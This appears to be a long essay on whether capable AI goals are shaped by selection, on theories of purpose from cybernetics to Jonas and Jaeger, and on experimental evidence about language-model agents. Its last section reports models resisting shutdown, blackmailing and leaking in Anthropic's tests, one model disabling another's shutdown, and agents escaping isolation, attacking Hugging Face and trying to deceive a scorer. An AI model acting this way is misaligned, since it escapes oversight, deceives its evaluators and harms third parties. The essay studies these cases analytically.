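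Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Altruism evolves in nature mainly among relatives or individuals who can return favours, and he doubts that these conditions would protect humans from AIs superior to them in every way. His prediction differs from Land's, because an agent can selfishly pursue its own survival, as a tapeworm does, without any interest in intelligence.

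Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the same conditions, yet breeders have produced many gentle, obedient kinds, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. This selection favoured roughly the opposite of selfishness. The outcome depends on whether selection is blind or directed by someone who can foresee its results.

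The two philosophers call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. AI systems meet this test. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, but people still decide which models to release, and GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. The traits that spread in a domesticated population depend largely on what the breeders want. Those traits aren't necessarily safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal machines.

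Competition between companies might take that choice away from them. Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of aviation, which became much safer while airlines were competing for passengers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. They admit that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that its designers understand it less well. But early plant breeders knew nothing about DNA, and they still chose which plants to grow, even though some of their crops turned out poisonous.

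Unlike a crop, an advanced AI could work out what its breeders are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would deceive its makers this way only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. This doesn't seem quite right, because an AI that wanted paperclips might pretend to be obedient simply because it couldn't make them if its makers discarded it. It would need self-preservation only as a subgoal, and their paper deliberately leaves instrumental convergence aside. Breeders who can judge only behaviour might then spread a goal they never meant to select.

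Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", meaning they reproduce without human control, as computer viruses do. If such systems competed blindly for computing power and money over many generations, one would expect them to be selfish. But the two doubt that a superintelligence would submit to a blind process when it could plan its own evolution.

Planning would let a machine choose successors that shared its goal, which counts against Land's theory. But lineages would still compete, and even if two of them both chose their successors carefully, one with a goal that slowed its growth would fall behind the other.

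### One winner and its copies

The competition would end if one machine won it and became a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge. If a paperclip maximiser became one, a 1 per cent loss would delay some of its paperclips, but no other lineage could overtake it.

The April 2026 essay grants that this could happen and calls it the real crux. It argues that a singleton would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. In a later comment, the author compared singletons to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time, then decayed while competition continued among their parts.

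A singleton that needs intelligence doesn't have to value it for its own sake. The paperclip maximiser could run a vast research programme for as long as its paperclips were in danger. Empires are also an imperfect comparison. They consist of people who have their own aims, grow old and must persuade each new generation to carry on, whereas a machine might staff its empire with exact copies of itself.

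Exact copying matters because selection needs variation. Living cells typically make no more than one error for every ten billion letters of DNA they copy, but over many generations those errors supply much of the variation that selection acts on. Software can be copied far more accurately if each copy is checked with a checksum, a short number calculated from a file that almost always changes when the file does. If the checksum is 64 bits long, a random error has roughly a 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ chance of leaving it the same. If one copy in a million contained an error, only about one in 2 × 10²⁵ would contain an error that the check missed. Copies could also inspect one another and switch off any that had changed.

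This works for a file that never needs to change, but a machine that learns has to change. Ellen argues that correcting a flipped bit is much easier than recognising a mistaken idea or an unexpected effect of many machines working together. The singleton could keep its goal in a protected file and let the rest of its mind learn. But, as with the diamond maximiser, the goal may stop making sense when the singleton's understanding of physics changes. Each copy might then have to reinterpret the goal for itself.

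Distance would make agreement harder. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a copy at one end would wait about 200,000 years for a reply from the other. If the copies learned different physics in the meantime and disagreed about whether carbon-14 counts as diamond, the singleton might become two competitors.

A simple goal might survive this better than a complicated one. One commenter on a draft of the essay thought engineers could build some narrow goals permanently into a chip, whereas more ambitious goals might contain hidden contradictions. If so, a singleton could preserve the goal of making paperclips more easily than a rich, open-ended interest in intelligence, which is the opposite of what the essay predicts.

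### Whether the most intelligent competitor wins

Land assumes that greater intelligence wins in the long run. A commenter on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* offered ants as a counterexample, since they are extremely successful despite having tiny brains and evolving slowly. The commenter argued that small programs could copy themselves easily and adopt useful tricks from their competitors, so huge numbers of them might beat a few brilliant machines by being faster and more varied. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the universe, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt.

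Another critic based a similar objection on physics. Thinking uses up negentropy, the resource that lets an agent erase information and do other work, so selection penalises any thinking that gains the agent less negentropy than it uses. As in the earlier calculation about two lineages, a lineage that devotes 1 per cent of its growth to intelligence it doesn't need will be behind by a factor of 23,000 after 1,000 generations. A machine that values intelligence only as a means can stop devoting resources to it when the returns no longer justify them, as the sea squirt does when it digests part of its brain. One that values intelligence for its own sake has a reason to continue, and so has the kind of disadvantage that the essay attributes to the paperclip maximiser.

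The critic imagined "locusts", self-copying probes with just enough intelligence to spread through space and consume whatever they find. Others replied that the benefits of intelligence have often outweighed the resources it uses, and that human brains use much more energy than ants' brains but give humans abilities ants lack. One of them expected the winners of a conflict in space to combine many kinds of mind, including very intelligent ones.

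Part of the disagreement is about how much is left to discover. As long as new knowledge keeps opening up new sources of energy, lineages that look for it will tend to grow faster. But physics may contain only a limited number of useful discoveries. Once the competitors found them all, research would use energy and bring no benefit. The machines that spread fastest would still protect themselves and gather resources, as Land expects, but they would have no use for further self-improvement, the drive he ranks highest.

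## The torpedo, the bacterium and whether purposes need a particular physical form

A lineage of machines can keep or lose an interest in paperclips only if a machine can have one. Engineers and philosophers have argued about this since the 1940s, when weapons began to steer themselves. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces one starting point of the debate to a device that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build for anti-aircraft gunners. The device was meant to predict from tracking data where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as narrowing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

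Wiener and Bigelow turned this idea into a definition with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) calls an object's behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The object must also supply the energy for what it does, so a thrown stone doesn't qualify.

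"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that not every machine is purposeful. The maker of a roulette wheel wants it to have no purpose. A clock is useful, but its hands aren't moving toward any final condition. A gun fires just as well at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because it steers by its own error. The further its course is from the target, the harder it turns back, which engineers call negative feedback.

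Suppose a torpedo is pointing e degrees away from its target, and each second it turns back by k times the error. After one second the error is

(1 − k) × e.

If k is 0.5 and the torpedo starts 40 degrees off, its errors are 40, 20, 10 and 5 degrees, and it closes in. If k is 2.5, they are 40, −60, 90 and −135 degrees, so it swings from side to side and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this failure with the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills.

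The patient still wants a drink, so his purpose can't simply be the condition in which his movements end. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) accepts this for people. It calls the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, because a person chooses to take a drink and the muscle movements follow. For other things, the only test is whether an observer may interpret their behaviour as directed to a goal. Much of the later argument is about whether a torpedo's purpose is a fact about the torpedo, as the patient's is about him, or only an observer's interpretation.

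### Goals that don't exist

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) first objected that the 1943 paper's definitions are too broad. The paper counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a still object "behaves" if the things around it move. The paper also never explains "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. A wind-up toy that runs down beside a chair has used its own energy to reach a definite relationship with the chair, but nobody would say it was trying to get there.

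A definition of purpose that requires feedback excludes the toy but includes the thermostat. A thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees also holds its own sensor at 20 degrees and keeps the boiler burning for part of each hour. People say its goal is the room's temperature because they want warm rooms. Richard Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly relying on human purposes.

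His best-known objection concerns goals that don't exist. The 1943 definition describes a goal as a relationship with another object or event, and feedback requires signals from that object or event. But a prospector can spend his life looking for a rumoured gold mine that never existed. Because there is no mine, he can't receive signals from it or reach the relationship the definition requires, but he clearly has a purpose.

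In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that their critic seemed to "emphatically object" to almost everything in the paper. A natural way to explain the search for a missing mine is to put the goal inside the seeker. The prospector carries a description of the mine and compares what he finds with it. A torpedo could likewise store the sound of a class of ship that no longer exists and search for it until its fuel ran out. It would steer by the mismatch between the world and its stored description.

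This repair works for both the torpedo and the prospector, but it means no longer defining purpose by outward behaviour alone. It also brings the definition close to the stricter account of an optimiser from Hubinger and his co-authors, in which the system explicitly represents the standard it searches by. A critic might ask for more than a stored description. The prospector digs because he wants gold and believes there is some in the hill, and the critic can deny that anything in a torpedo counts as wanting or believing.

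### What orthogonality needs from matter

Critics of the orthogonality thesis who say that purposes can't exist apart from physical systems may be attacking a claim that its defenders don't need. We can think of a goal as an abstract object. The utility function "number of paperclips" is a mathematical rule, and like the number seven it has no weight or location. Physics doesn't constrain such rules, so one can rank possible futures by how many teacups orbit Neptune, but a rule alone doesn't make anything happen.

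To affect anything, a goal has to exist in some physical form, such as charges in a memory chip, but it may not need one particular form. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one particular state of the human brain, because an octopus can presumably be in pain too, and its nervous system is built very differently. Pain plays the same role in both species. Injury causes it, and it makes the animal pull away and avoid whatever hurt it. If wanting is also defined by its role, then a torpedo, an octopus and a person could all have goals.

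Putnam later saw a problem with this view. A rock passes through many physical states in an hour, and someone could pair them with the steps of any simple program. If that pairing were enough for the rock to run the program, every rock would have every simple goal. The usual answer is that the pairing must also hold for things that might have happened but didn't. The torpedo would have turned left if the ship had, but the rock's states match the program only in a list that someone wrote afterwards.

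The orthogonality thesis is about possible agents, so it requires only that whatever can support brilliant planning can also support more or less any goal. This is weaker than the claim that goals can exist in many kinds of matter. If only living tissue could have goals, the thesis would still apply to brilliant living things, and a superintelligence grown from neurons might want only paperclips.

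So the claim that goals need a special kind of matter would threaten the thesis only if that matter brought particular goals with it. The claim could still undermine the usual warnings about AI, which are about silicon machines.

### Purposes as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that whether a system wants something depends largely on how well an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. In his example, an observer could predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, but this would take far too long. Predicting the move from the program would be easier but still laborious. The observer could instead assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and work out which move would be best. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He thought that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts has goals,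 and that nothing has goals in any other sense.

This doesn't make goals imaginary. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's office. They would still miss something if they didn't notice that a phone call, a typed message or a nod to a colleague could each have bought the same shares. The stance can also fail. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there tells us nothing new about lecterns.

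Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who studies simple computer programs, gives the observer an even larger role. In *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016), he says he once assumed that brains do far more sophisticated computation than clouds or rivers, but then found that they don't. He therefore thinks the saying that the weather has a mind of its own isn't as silly as it sounds. In his view, people are set apart by the history that gave them their purposes, including their biology and culture. For example, a thousand years ago nobody would have understood why a person might spend an hour walking on a treadmill.

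A machine can carry out a goal, but Wolfram sees no way to automate inventing one. His own methods may explain why. He has computers search through a trillion tiny programs and keeps any that prove useful, perhaps for generating random numbers or composing tunes. He compares this to mining a metal and then finding a use for its magnetic properties. The program already existed, but it had no purpose until somebody found a use for it.

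This suits programs that people find and put to use, but it is harder to apply to a program that acts in the world by itself. Wolfram discussed such programs with Yudkowsky for more than four hours in November 2024. The podcast's summary, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), says Wolfram accepted that there might be risks but doubted that AI systems would necessarily become goal-directed in the way Yudkowsky fears. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, a LessWrong essay, says Wolfram spent a long time on what "wanting" means and whether saying that a machine wants something treats it as human.

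*Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, another LessWrong essay, traces his doubts to an assumption that only theories stated in non-mental terms can be objectively true. In the discussion he also doubted that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, and said that "ethics is not a scientific field". The essay answers that people routinely predict one another by asking what they would do in the other person's place, and are often right. It acknowledges that this method would fail for a superintelligence, which wouldn't be much like a modified human. But an observer could still predict that a superintelligence would face the same physical world as everyone else and would seek what is useful there.

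### A forest fire and the meaning of "fire"

One listener remembered Yudkowsky saying, near the end, that he was reporting a forest fire and Wolfram was asking him to define fire. His point was that we can predict where a machine will steer events without first settling whether it really wants anything.

Wolfram's best-known idea doesn't necessarily count against this, because a process can be unpredictable in its details and still have a predictable result. He calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find out what it will do any faster than by running it, and New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) notes that he returned to the idea throughout the conversation. Nobody can say exactly what path a torpedo will take through a rough sea without simulating every wave, but it is much easier to predict that it will reach the ship. A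 weak player can't predict a strong chess engine's moves, or he would be a strong player himself, but he can predict that he will lose.

Yudkowsky also dislikes the phrase "AI risk". MIRI (2025) quotes him as saying that if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk". People would also try to stop the asteroid without first asking whether it wanted to hit the Earth. But the comparison leaves out why it is useful to talk about goals. A torpedo that is pushed off course turns back towards the ship, which an asteroid deflected by a rocket would not do. Anyone trying to stop the torpedo needs to know this, and "it wants to hit the ship" is a short way of saying it.

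This also helps with Wolfram's example of the weather. A storm may do as much computing as a brain, but it wouldn't change course to follow a town that had been moved out of its path. A river is a harder case, since it flows round a boulder and still reaches the sea. But it only flows downhill, so it can't climb over a ridge, as an agent that wanted to reach the sea might. Goal-seeking therefore comes in degrees, depending on how many kinds of obstacle a thing can get past and how far ahead it can plan.

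Observers may still disagree about what the goal is. Suppose one engineer says a torpedo wants to hit the ship and another says it wants to reach the loudest engine noise. They will make the same predictions until the ship drops a noisy decoy. If the torpedo turns towards the decoy, the second engineer was right. So a description of a goal can be wrong, even if we don't have to describe things in terms of goals.

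By the later hours of the conversation, Wolfram was himself talking about steering towards goals. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* reports that he accepted that small quirks of training might leave an AI with a goal nobody intended, and then asked whether an arbitrary goal is usually deadly. He seemed to think of possible goals as like the shapes of mollusc shells, which come in nearly every form that geometry allows, each with some place in its environment. But the shape of its shell gives a mollusc no reason to take over its surroundings, while Omohundro argues that many quite different goals would give a capable machine reasons to do so.

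He also suggested that an AI thinking a million times faster than a person might not need the concept of space, and might have a physics that was alien to humans but equally valid. The essay answers that people could still describe the AI's actions in their own physics and use that description to find out whether it was going to kill them.

### A bacterium looking for sugar

The bacterium *E. coli* moves towards sugar by comparing the amount around it with the amount a few seconds earlier, because it is far too small to steer by comparing the amounts at its two ends. It swims roughly straight for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. If the amount of sugar is rising, it delays the next tumble. Suppose it swims 20 micrometres a second, and its runs towards the sugar last 1.5 seconds on average while its runs away last 1 second. Each pair of runs then brings it 20 × (1.5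 − 1) = 10 micrometres closer to the sugar, several times its own length.

Rosenblueth and colleagues would put the bacterium and a simple torpedo in the same class. Their example is the amoeba, which follows whatever attracts it and, as far as anyone could tell, doesn't try to predict where a moving source will go. They had found no special quality that separated living things from machines, though they knew the two are very different inside, one being mostly protein and the other mostly metal.

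The philosopher Hans Jonas, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, thought they had missed one. He argued that a torpedo serves a purpose but doesn't have one. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself from the matter and energy it takes in, or it ceases to exist, so it has something at stake, unlike the torpedo. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela later coined the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for the way a cell continually makes its own parts. At first they refused to draw any conclusion about purpose from this, but Varela eventually adopted a view like Jonas's. On this view, a sugar molecule is food only in relation to a cell that needs it.

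Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains how a cell keeps itself going. It makes proteins and fats from nutrients, and these fold and assemble into working parts only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. To maintain that composition, the cell has to control what passes through its outer membrane. The membrane and its pumps are made of those same proteins and fats, so each process depends on the others. A candle flame also keeps itself going by using up energy, but it doesn't use that energy to build the wick and wax that confine it.

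Jaeger therefore concludes that a cell has a goal nobody gave it, which is to go on existing. Swimming towards sugar serves that goal. An algorithm doesn't have to do anything to persist, because somebody can store it, delete it and load it again, and it will work as well as before. It pursues any goal on behalf of whoever supplied its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. He applies this to language models too, since people set them the task of completing text, however broad that task is.

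A torpedo and a bacterium differ in who loses when they make a mistake. In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards certain chemicals that it can't use as food. A bacterium that reaches one of these has succeeded by the standard of its feedback mechanism, but it has still made a mistake, because it needs food and hasn't found any. A torpedo that chases a decoy has made a mistake too, but that mistake matters to the navy, whereas the bacterium may itself starve.

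### Whose goal is it?

Jaeger's argument combines a claim about who owns a machine's goals with a claim about what machines will be able to do. He doesn't deny that machines behave as goal-seekers, and he allows that algorithms can have purposes, choose among tasks without direct human intervention, and contain models of the physical world. A ship's captain who agreed with him that a torpedo has no goal of its own would still turn the ship sharply to avoid it.

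The claim about ownership is weaker than it looks, because a goal can come from outside a system and still belong to it. Dennett imagined a person who wants to stay frozen until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry the freezer around, find energy and keep out of danger. The robot's goals seem to be the sleeper's. But natural selection built human bodies to carry genes around in much the same way, and people don't conclude that their love for their children belongs to their genes. Jaeger could answer that genes aren't agents and never gave anyone instructions. That is true, but it doesn't show that a goal given by an agent can't also belong to the robot that receives it.

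Training creates another difficulty. Nobody wanted the CoinRun agents to ignore the coin and run to the end of the level. Jaeger says that when people train a system on data, they specify its objective in "a very implicit and indirect manner". But an aim the trainers didn't want can hardly be theirs. Either it belongs to the agent, or an algorithm can pursue a goal on nobody's behalf, which would make his rule that an algorithm "always acts on behalf of an agent" false.

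Jaeger's claim about ability matters more for predicting what AI will do. He argues that real problems don't come neatly defined, and that defining one requires first deciding what is relevant, which is another problem that needs defining, and so on for ever. He thinks living things escape this regress because their needs make some things matter to them, while algorithms are confined to a small, fully specified world. From this he concluded in 2023 that a generally intelligent AI running free of human control was extremely unlikely.

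That forecast now looks wrong, since AI agents complete long software projects from loosely worded requests and decide for themselves what to look at along the way. The argument behind it also has a gap. According to Jaeger, a bacterium can tell food from poison because it has evolved mechanisms for doing so. It doesn't search through every possibility to work out what is relevant. If natural selection can build a sense of relevance into a cell, training might build one into a network that isn't alive.

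He also says that machines have no intrinsic drive to preserve themselves. Bostrom and Omohundro can agree, because their chess robot would guard its power supply even without such a drive. So somebody could accept everything the self-maintenance theorists say about ownership and still expect a capable machine to resist being switched off.

Ownership may matter for other reasons. If a torpedo has nothing at stake, nobody wrongs it by dismantling it. If a machine's goals are always some person's, that person can't blame the machine. Jaeger is particularly concerned with this, and ends by saying that responsibility lies with human beings because they are the ones with agency. But a manufacturer can be responsible for what a machine does whether or not the machine has goals, just as people are responsible for their dogs even though dogs plainly want things.

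### A factory that rebuilds itself

Jonas's argument would apply to a machine if the machine had to keep rebuilding itself. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger is a small step in that direction, though it can't make its own parts. A much larger step would be a factory that mined its own ore, smelted it and made its own chips, like the self-sufficient system Landry and Ellen describe. Suppose those chips run the program that directs the mining. The factory would then have something at stake in much the way a cell does, because if it stopped repairing itself, it would rust and the program would stop running.

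Jaeger sets stricter conditions. He says an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware according to its own goals, which would require much more flexible materials and a kind of computer that doesn't separate hardware from software. In a cell, the two can't be separated, because DNA carries the code for the enzymes that read it. He expects that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come out of a biology laboratory. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had similarly suggested that engineers who learned enough about proteins might one day build robots with a mammal's structure as well as its behaviour.

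But the factory has a circle of the same kind, because its program directs the making of the chips that run the program. Somebody could copy the program and run it elsewhere, but to some extent this is true of cells as well. In 2010 a team led by the biologist Craig Venter built a bacterium's entire set of genes from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under its new instructions. The team needed an existing cell, just as anyone who copied the factory's program would need an existing factory. And not every cell has to work constantly to survive. Laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for years, and many revive when thawed.

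A simulated navigator that controls a real rudder will steer a real ship, because steering consists of turning information about the ship's position into movements of the rudder. So steering is an exception to the objection that a computer only simulates goal-seeking, as it might simulate a storm without breaking any real windows. Making proteins takes more than processing information, so a computer that simulates a cell doesn't feed or repair anything. The factory would likewise have to smelt with actual furnaces, and if it did, its repairs would be real.

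Even if self-maintenance is what makes a system's goals its own, that gives no lasting assurance about machines. The machines that people would find hardest to control are those that no longer need people for power, repairs or spare parts, and on Jonas's account these would also come closest to having goals of their own.

The account could still restrict what such a machine wants. Jaeger says that the primary goal of any organism is to stay alive. If this held for everything that maintains itself, every true agent would share that final goal, and a machine that wanted only paperclips would be impossible. To see how the two goals differ, suppose the factory weighs 1,000 tonnes, has no enemies, and has turned all the other metal it can reach into paperclips. If each paperclip weighs a gram, it could make roughly another billion by feeding itself into its own furnaces, with a last simple machine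 left over. A paperclip maximiser would do this, but a machine that wanted above all to survive would keep itself running.

Not all living things make the second choice. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most such exceptions by their benefit to offspring or other relatives, and treats human suicide as a special case. But if a salmon can use up its body to reproduce, then being a system that rebuilds itself doesn't determine what the rebuilding is ultimately for. In the same way, a factory with goals as much its own as any salmon's could maintain itself for a million years and then turn itself into paperclips.

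## Language-model agents and the evidence for shared subgoals

Companies now sell language-model agents that work on a task for hours or days without help. Engineers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then reward it for the answers and actions they want. An agent is such a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands on a computer, look at the results and choose its next step. If Omohundro and Bostrom were right about capable goal-seekers, these agents should sometimes resist being switched off, or acquire access and computing power that nobody gave them.

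### A maths quiz with a shutdown warning

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies whether people can keep control of AI systems, gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, it received a message saying that running the command again would shut it down, so a model that allowed the shutdown would leave the list unfinished. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

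Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that the instruction applied even to unfinished work, and 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that stricter wording raised Grok 4's resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade tested its wording both in the user's message and in the system prompt (the instructions a model gets before a conversation begins), which may explain the difference.

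A team at Google DeepMind ran its own version of the quiz on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. It used a stricter measure than Palisade's. A model passed only if it requested the next problem immediately, so one that first looked around or tried to hand in its answers early counted as disobeying. The table gives the results from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

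| Version of the quiz | Runs in which Gemini obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| The user warns that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| The user adds that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the user also says that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

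OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. Complying in every run doesn't prove that a model would never resist. If Gemini disobeyed three times in every 1,000 runs on average, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of complying in all 1,000. But the results make a strong urge to survive very unlikely in this setting, since the threat of replacement should have brought it out.

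Gemini's written reasoning suggests a more mundane explanation. Whenever it disobeyed after a warning, it wrote that it had to finish the quiz or at least save its progress. It also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle in 33 per cent of the disobedient runs without a warning and 89 per cent of the smaller number with one. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well conclude that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing.

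The DeepMind team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance. Palisade's researchers largely agree that the models were trying to finish the task, though they found that some clear instructions didn't eliminate the resistance. Palisade's clarified wording also worked less well than DeepMind's in DeepMind's own quiz.

### Does an unfinished quiz count?

None of this shows that instrumental convergence is wrong. Omohundro's chess robot has no urge to survive either, and guards its power supply only so that it can keep winning. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can submit its maths answers is doing the same thing on a small scale.

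Readers of the DeepMind post argued about this at length. One of the researchers distinguished a narrow kind of convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general kind, in which training has made the model protect itself whatever it is doing. He thought the quiz gave evidence only of the narrow kind. A critic answered that the narrow kind was the one he had always worried about. He said a model could get a different goal in every conversation, work out each time that staying on would help, and so behave like a machine that wanted to survive.

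The researcher was less worried by this, because if people write the goal, they can also write limits, such as "letting us turn you off comes first". A goal that the model carried from one conversation to the next would be much harder to limit that way. The critic doubted that anyone could list every harmful shortcut in advance. An instruction about shutdown might stop a model from protecting itself but not from doing something else its user would hate.

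The argument is partly about how well instructions work, and a maths quiz provides little evidence about that. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that Palisade studied a single task in which resisting did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance after clear instructions came from one model.

### Blackmail and leaks

Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment placed 16 models in fictional companies, where they had more to lose and more harmful ways to avoid losing it. In the best-known scenario, a model read emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Some models used blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only pressure on them, and explicit instructions not to cause harm didn't reliably stop them.

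Other runs tested whether a model would leak confidential documents when its goal conflicted with the user's. All 16 models did so at least occasionally. LawAI, a research institute, reports leak rates of 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6 per cent for GPT-4o, but 99 or 100 per cent for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models.

These differences are hard to explain by the situation alone, since leaking would have helped every model achieve its assigned goal. They also don't divide by company, since Anthropic and OpenAI each had a model near both ends of the range. Something in how each model was made evidently affected whether it took a step it could identify as helpful, so a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

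### Four explanations of the same act

A model that avoids being shut down may have worked out that it can't finish its task once it is off. It may instead be imitating people, since the text it learned from is full of characters who try to stay alive, including fictional computers. Perhaps training rewarded it so often for getting past obstacles that it now does so by habit. Or it may have misunderstood what the user wanted. Varying the test could help distinguish between these explanations.

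| Explanation | Change to the test | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from a goal | Make shutdown help the task instead of interrupting it | The model lets the shutdown happen, or brings it about |
| Imitation of human text | Keep the task and the stakes, but remove whatever resembles a story about a threatened machine | Resistance falls |
| Habits rewarded in training | Compare models that learned from the same text but got different rewards for persistence | The model with more reward for persistence resists more, even when resisting gains it nothing |
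| Confusion about the task | State that the shutdown is real and not a puzzle, without ranking it against the quiz | Resistance stops |

DeepMind's experiment doesn't show whether Gemini disobeyed because it was confused about what the user meant or because it was reasoning correctly from its goals. The most successful instruction told Gemini what the user meant but also gave it a new top priority, so it could have worked either by clearing up confusion or by changing the model's goals. Complete obedience after the quiz ended also fits both explanations, because by then there was no conflict to be confused about and no task to protect.

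One reader suggested using further training instead of written instructions to give a model the goal that shutdown would interrupt. Resistance to shutdown would then be harder to blame on the wording. The researcher who replied expected the resistance to be stronger in that case.

In April, *Fortune* (2026) reported that a Google DeepMind team had found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal, which the team said businesses hardly ever do in practice. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, who studied whether models would protect one another, told *Fortune* that their prompts hadn't stressed goals either. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model after positive interactions with it.

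Protecting a friendly colleague doesn't obviously help an agent with its task, so it is poor evidence that the agent reasoned from the task to a subgoal. The agent could plausibly be imitating people in novels and news reports, who stand by their friends. But developers also train agents to work in teams, and a habit of helping teammates would look much the same. Testing a model before and after its teamwork training would help to separate imitation from the effects of that training.

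### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers designed all these experiments to see whether a model would misbehave. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gave a much larger, unplanned demonstration. The company was testing them on ExploitGym, a collection of security exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way, so OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents an impossible task.

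OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave one another messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

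Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure confirms that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret code for any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would examine the record of their actions and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how it worked. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she had assumed before the investigation that they wanted the answers. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents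 could have got full marks by submitting the codes they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in gaining credentials or shared infrastructure. That broader interest is the closest to what Bostrom meant by resource acquisition. The investigators didn't have time to check the sorting carefully.

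However, the agents did not always protect their own survival. Some of their experiments could succeed only if an agent risked crashing its own run or ruining its exercise, and agents repeatedly volunteered or gave in to pressure. One agent still had a very large budget left when others urged it to end its run for an experiment. It agreed, reasoning that its prospects were probably already close to nil. Another had set up an experiment that would report back to the group after it finished. It estimated that the experiment might well spoil its own result, so it deleted the experiment minutes before handing in its work.

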